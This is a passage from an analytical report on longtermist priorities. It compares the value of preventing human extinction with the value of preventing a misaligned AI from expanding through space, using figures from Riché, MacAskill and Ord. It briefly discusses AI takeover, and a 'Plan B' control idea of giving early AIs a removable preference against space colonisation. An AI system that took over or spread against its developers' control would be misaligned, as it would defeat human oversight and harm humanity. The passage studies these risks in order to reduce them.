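Riché therefore recommends putting less weight on preventing extinction as such, and more on making sure that anything that expands from Earth is aligned. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* names nuclear war and engineered diseases among the risks that would lose priority. It also argues for a "Plan B" in AI safety, which aims to stop a misaligned AI from spreading through space. Developers might, for example, give early AIs a strong preference against colonising space and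 remove it later, once they knew they could correct the systems. It's unclear whether such a preference would survive in an AI whose other goals had gone wrong.

Some work would be useful whichever priority is right. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* notes that pausing AI development would give people more time to prepare for many risks, including extinction and dictatorship. Preventing AI-assisted biological attacks targets extinction more directly, so Riché's argument would make the most difference there.

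Much of the apparent disagreement at the symposium was about the meaning of "extinction". MacAskill distinguished human extinction from the extinction of all intelligent life that originates on Earth. An AI that replaced humanity would cause only the first. By the second definition, most AI safety work improves the future of Earth's intelligent life rather than preventing its extinction, although AI takeover is usually described as an extinction risk. MacAskill put the chance that this century decides the extinction of all such life at very roughly 1 to 5 per cent.

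The table also implies that, on some assumptions, the distant future would be better without humanity. Suppose that if humanity survives, it is certain to produce an expansion of some kind. If humanity is typical and has a 30 per cent chance of a misaligned expansion, the expected value of its survival is 70, compared with 59 for extinction. But if humanity's chance of a misaligned expansion is 60 per cent, the expected value of its survival is only 40, which is lower than the value for extinction.

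That is mainly a reason to lower the 60 per cent. The calculation leaves out the more than eight billion people who would die, and ordinary morality gives very strong reasons to save them whatever happens in other galaxies. It also relies on an 84 per cent figure that comes mostly from counting copies of Earth. People who reject evidential decision theory and SIA have little reason to accept it.

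### If nobody else is within reach

In 2023 MacAskill wrote that someone could reasonably put a 90 per cent probability on aliens settling the star systems that humanity would otherwise settle, and could expect their civilisation to be about as valuable as ours. He argued that preventing human extinction would then mostly affect how those systems are used, not whether anyone uses them.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked on two of the earlier estimates in this report, replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe that humanity could ever affect. He added that the presence of several expanding civilisations is plausible enough to be worth analysing, though it isn't clear how they would interact. His doubt about neighbours fits the estimates made without SIA, which leave a large chance that life is extremely rare.

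Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that humanity is alone in that region, and that in the remaining 40 per cent of cases other civilisations would take 95 per cent of what humanity left and use it as well as humanity would have. The expected share lost through human extinction is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 62 per cent.

Even that understates what is at stake for someone who counts only direct effects and wants as many resources as possible put to good use, because humanity could take much more if it had no competitors. If neighbours would limit humanity to a tenth as much space, the resource-weighted loss is

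(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1)

or about 94 per cent. On these assumptions, preventing extinction keeps nearly all the importance it would have if humanity were certainly alone.

At the symposium, MacAskill suggested that the existence of other civilisations would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed, based on current estimates. The reduction is much smaller for someone who shares Ord's view and counts only direct effects. This dispute hardly affects the case for preventing a misaligned expansion, because such an expansion would waste the space whether or not anyone else could have used it.
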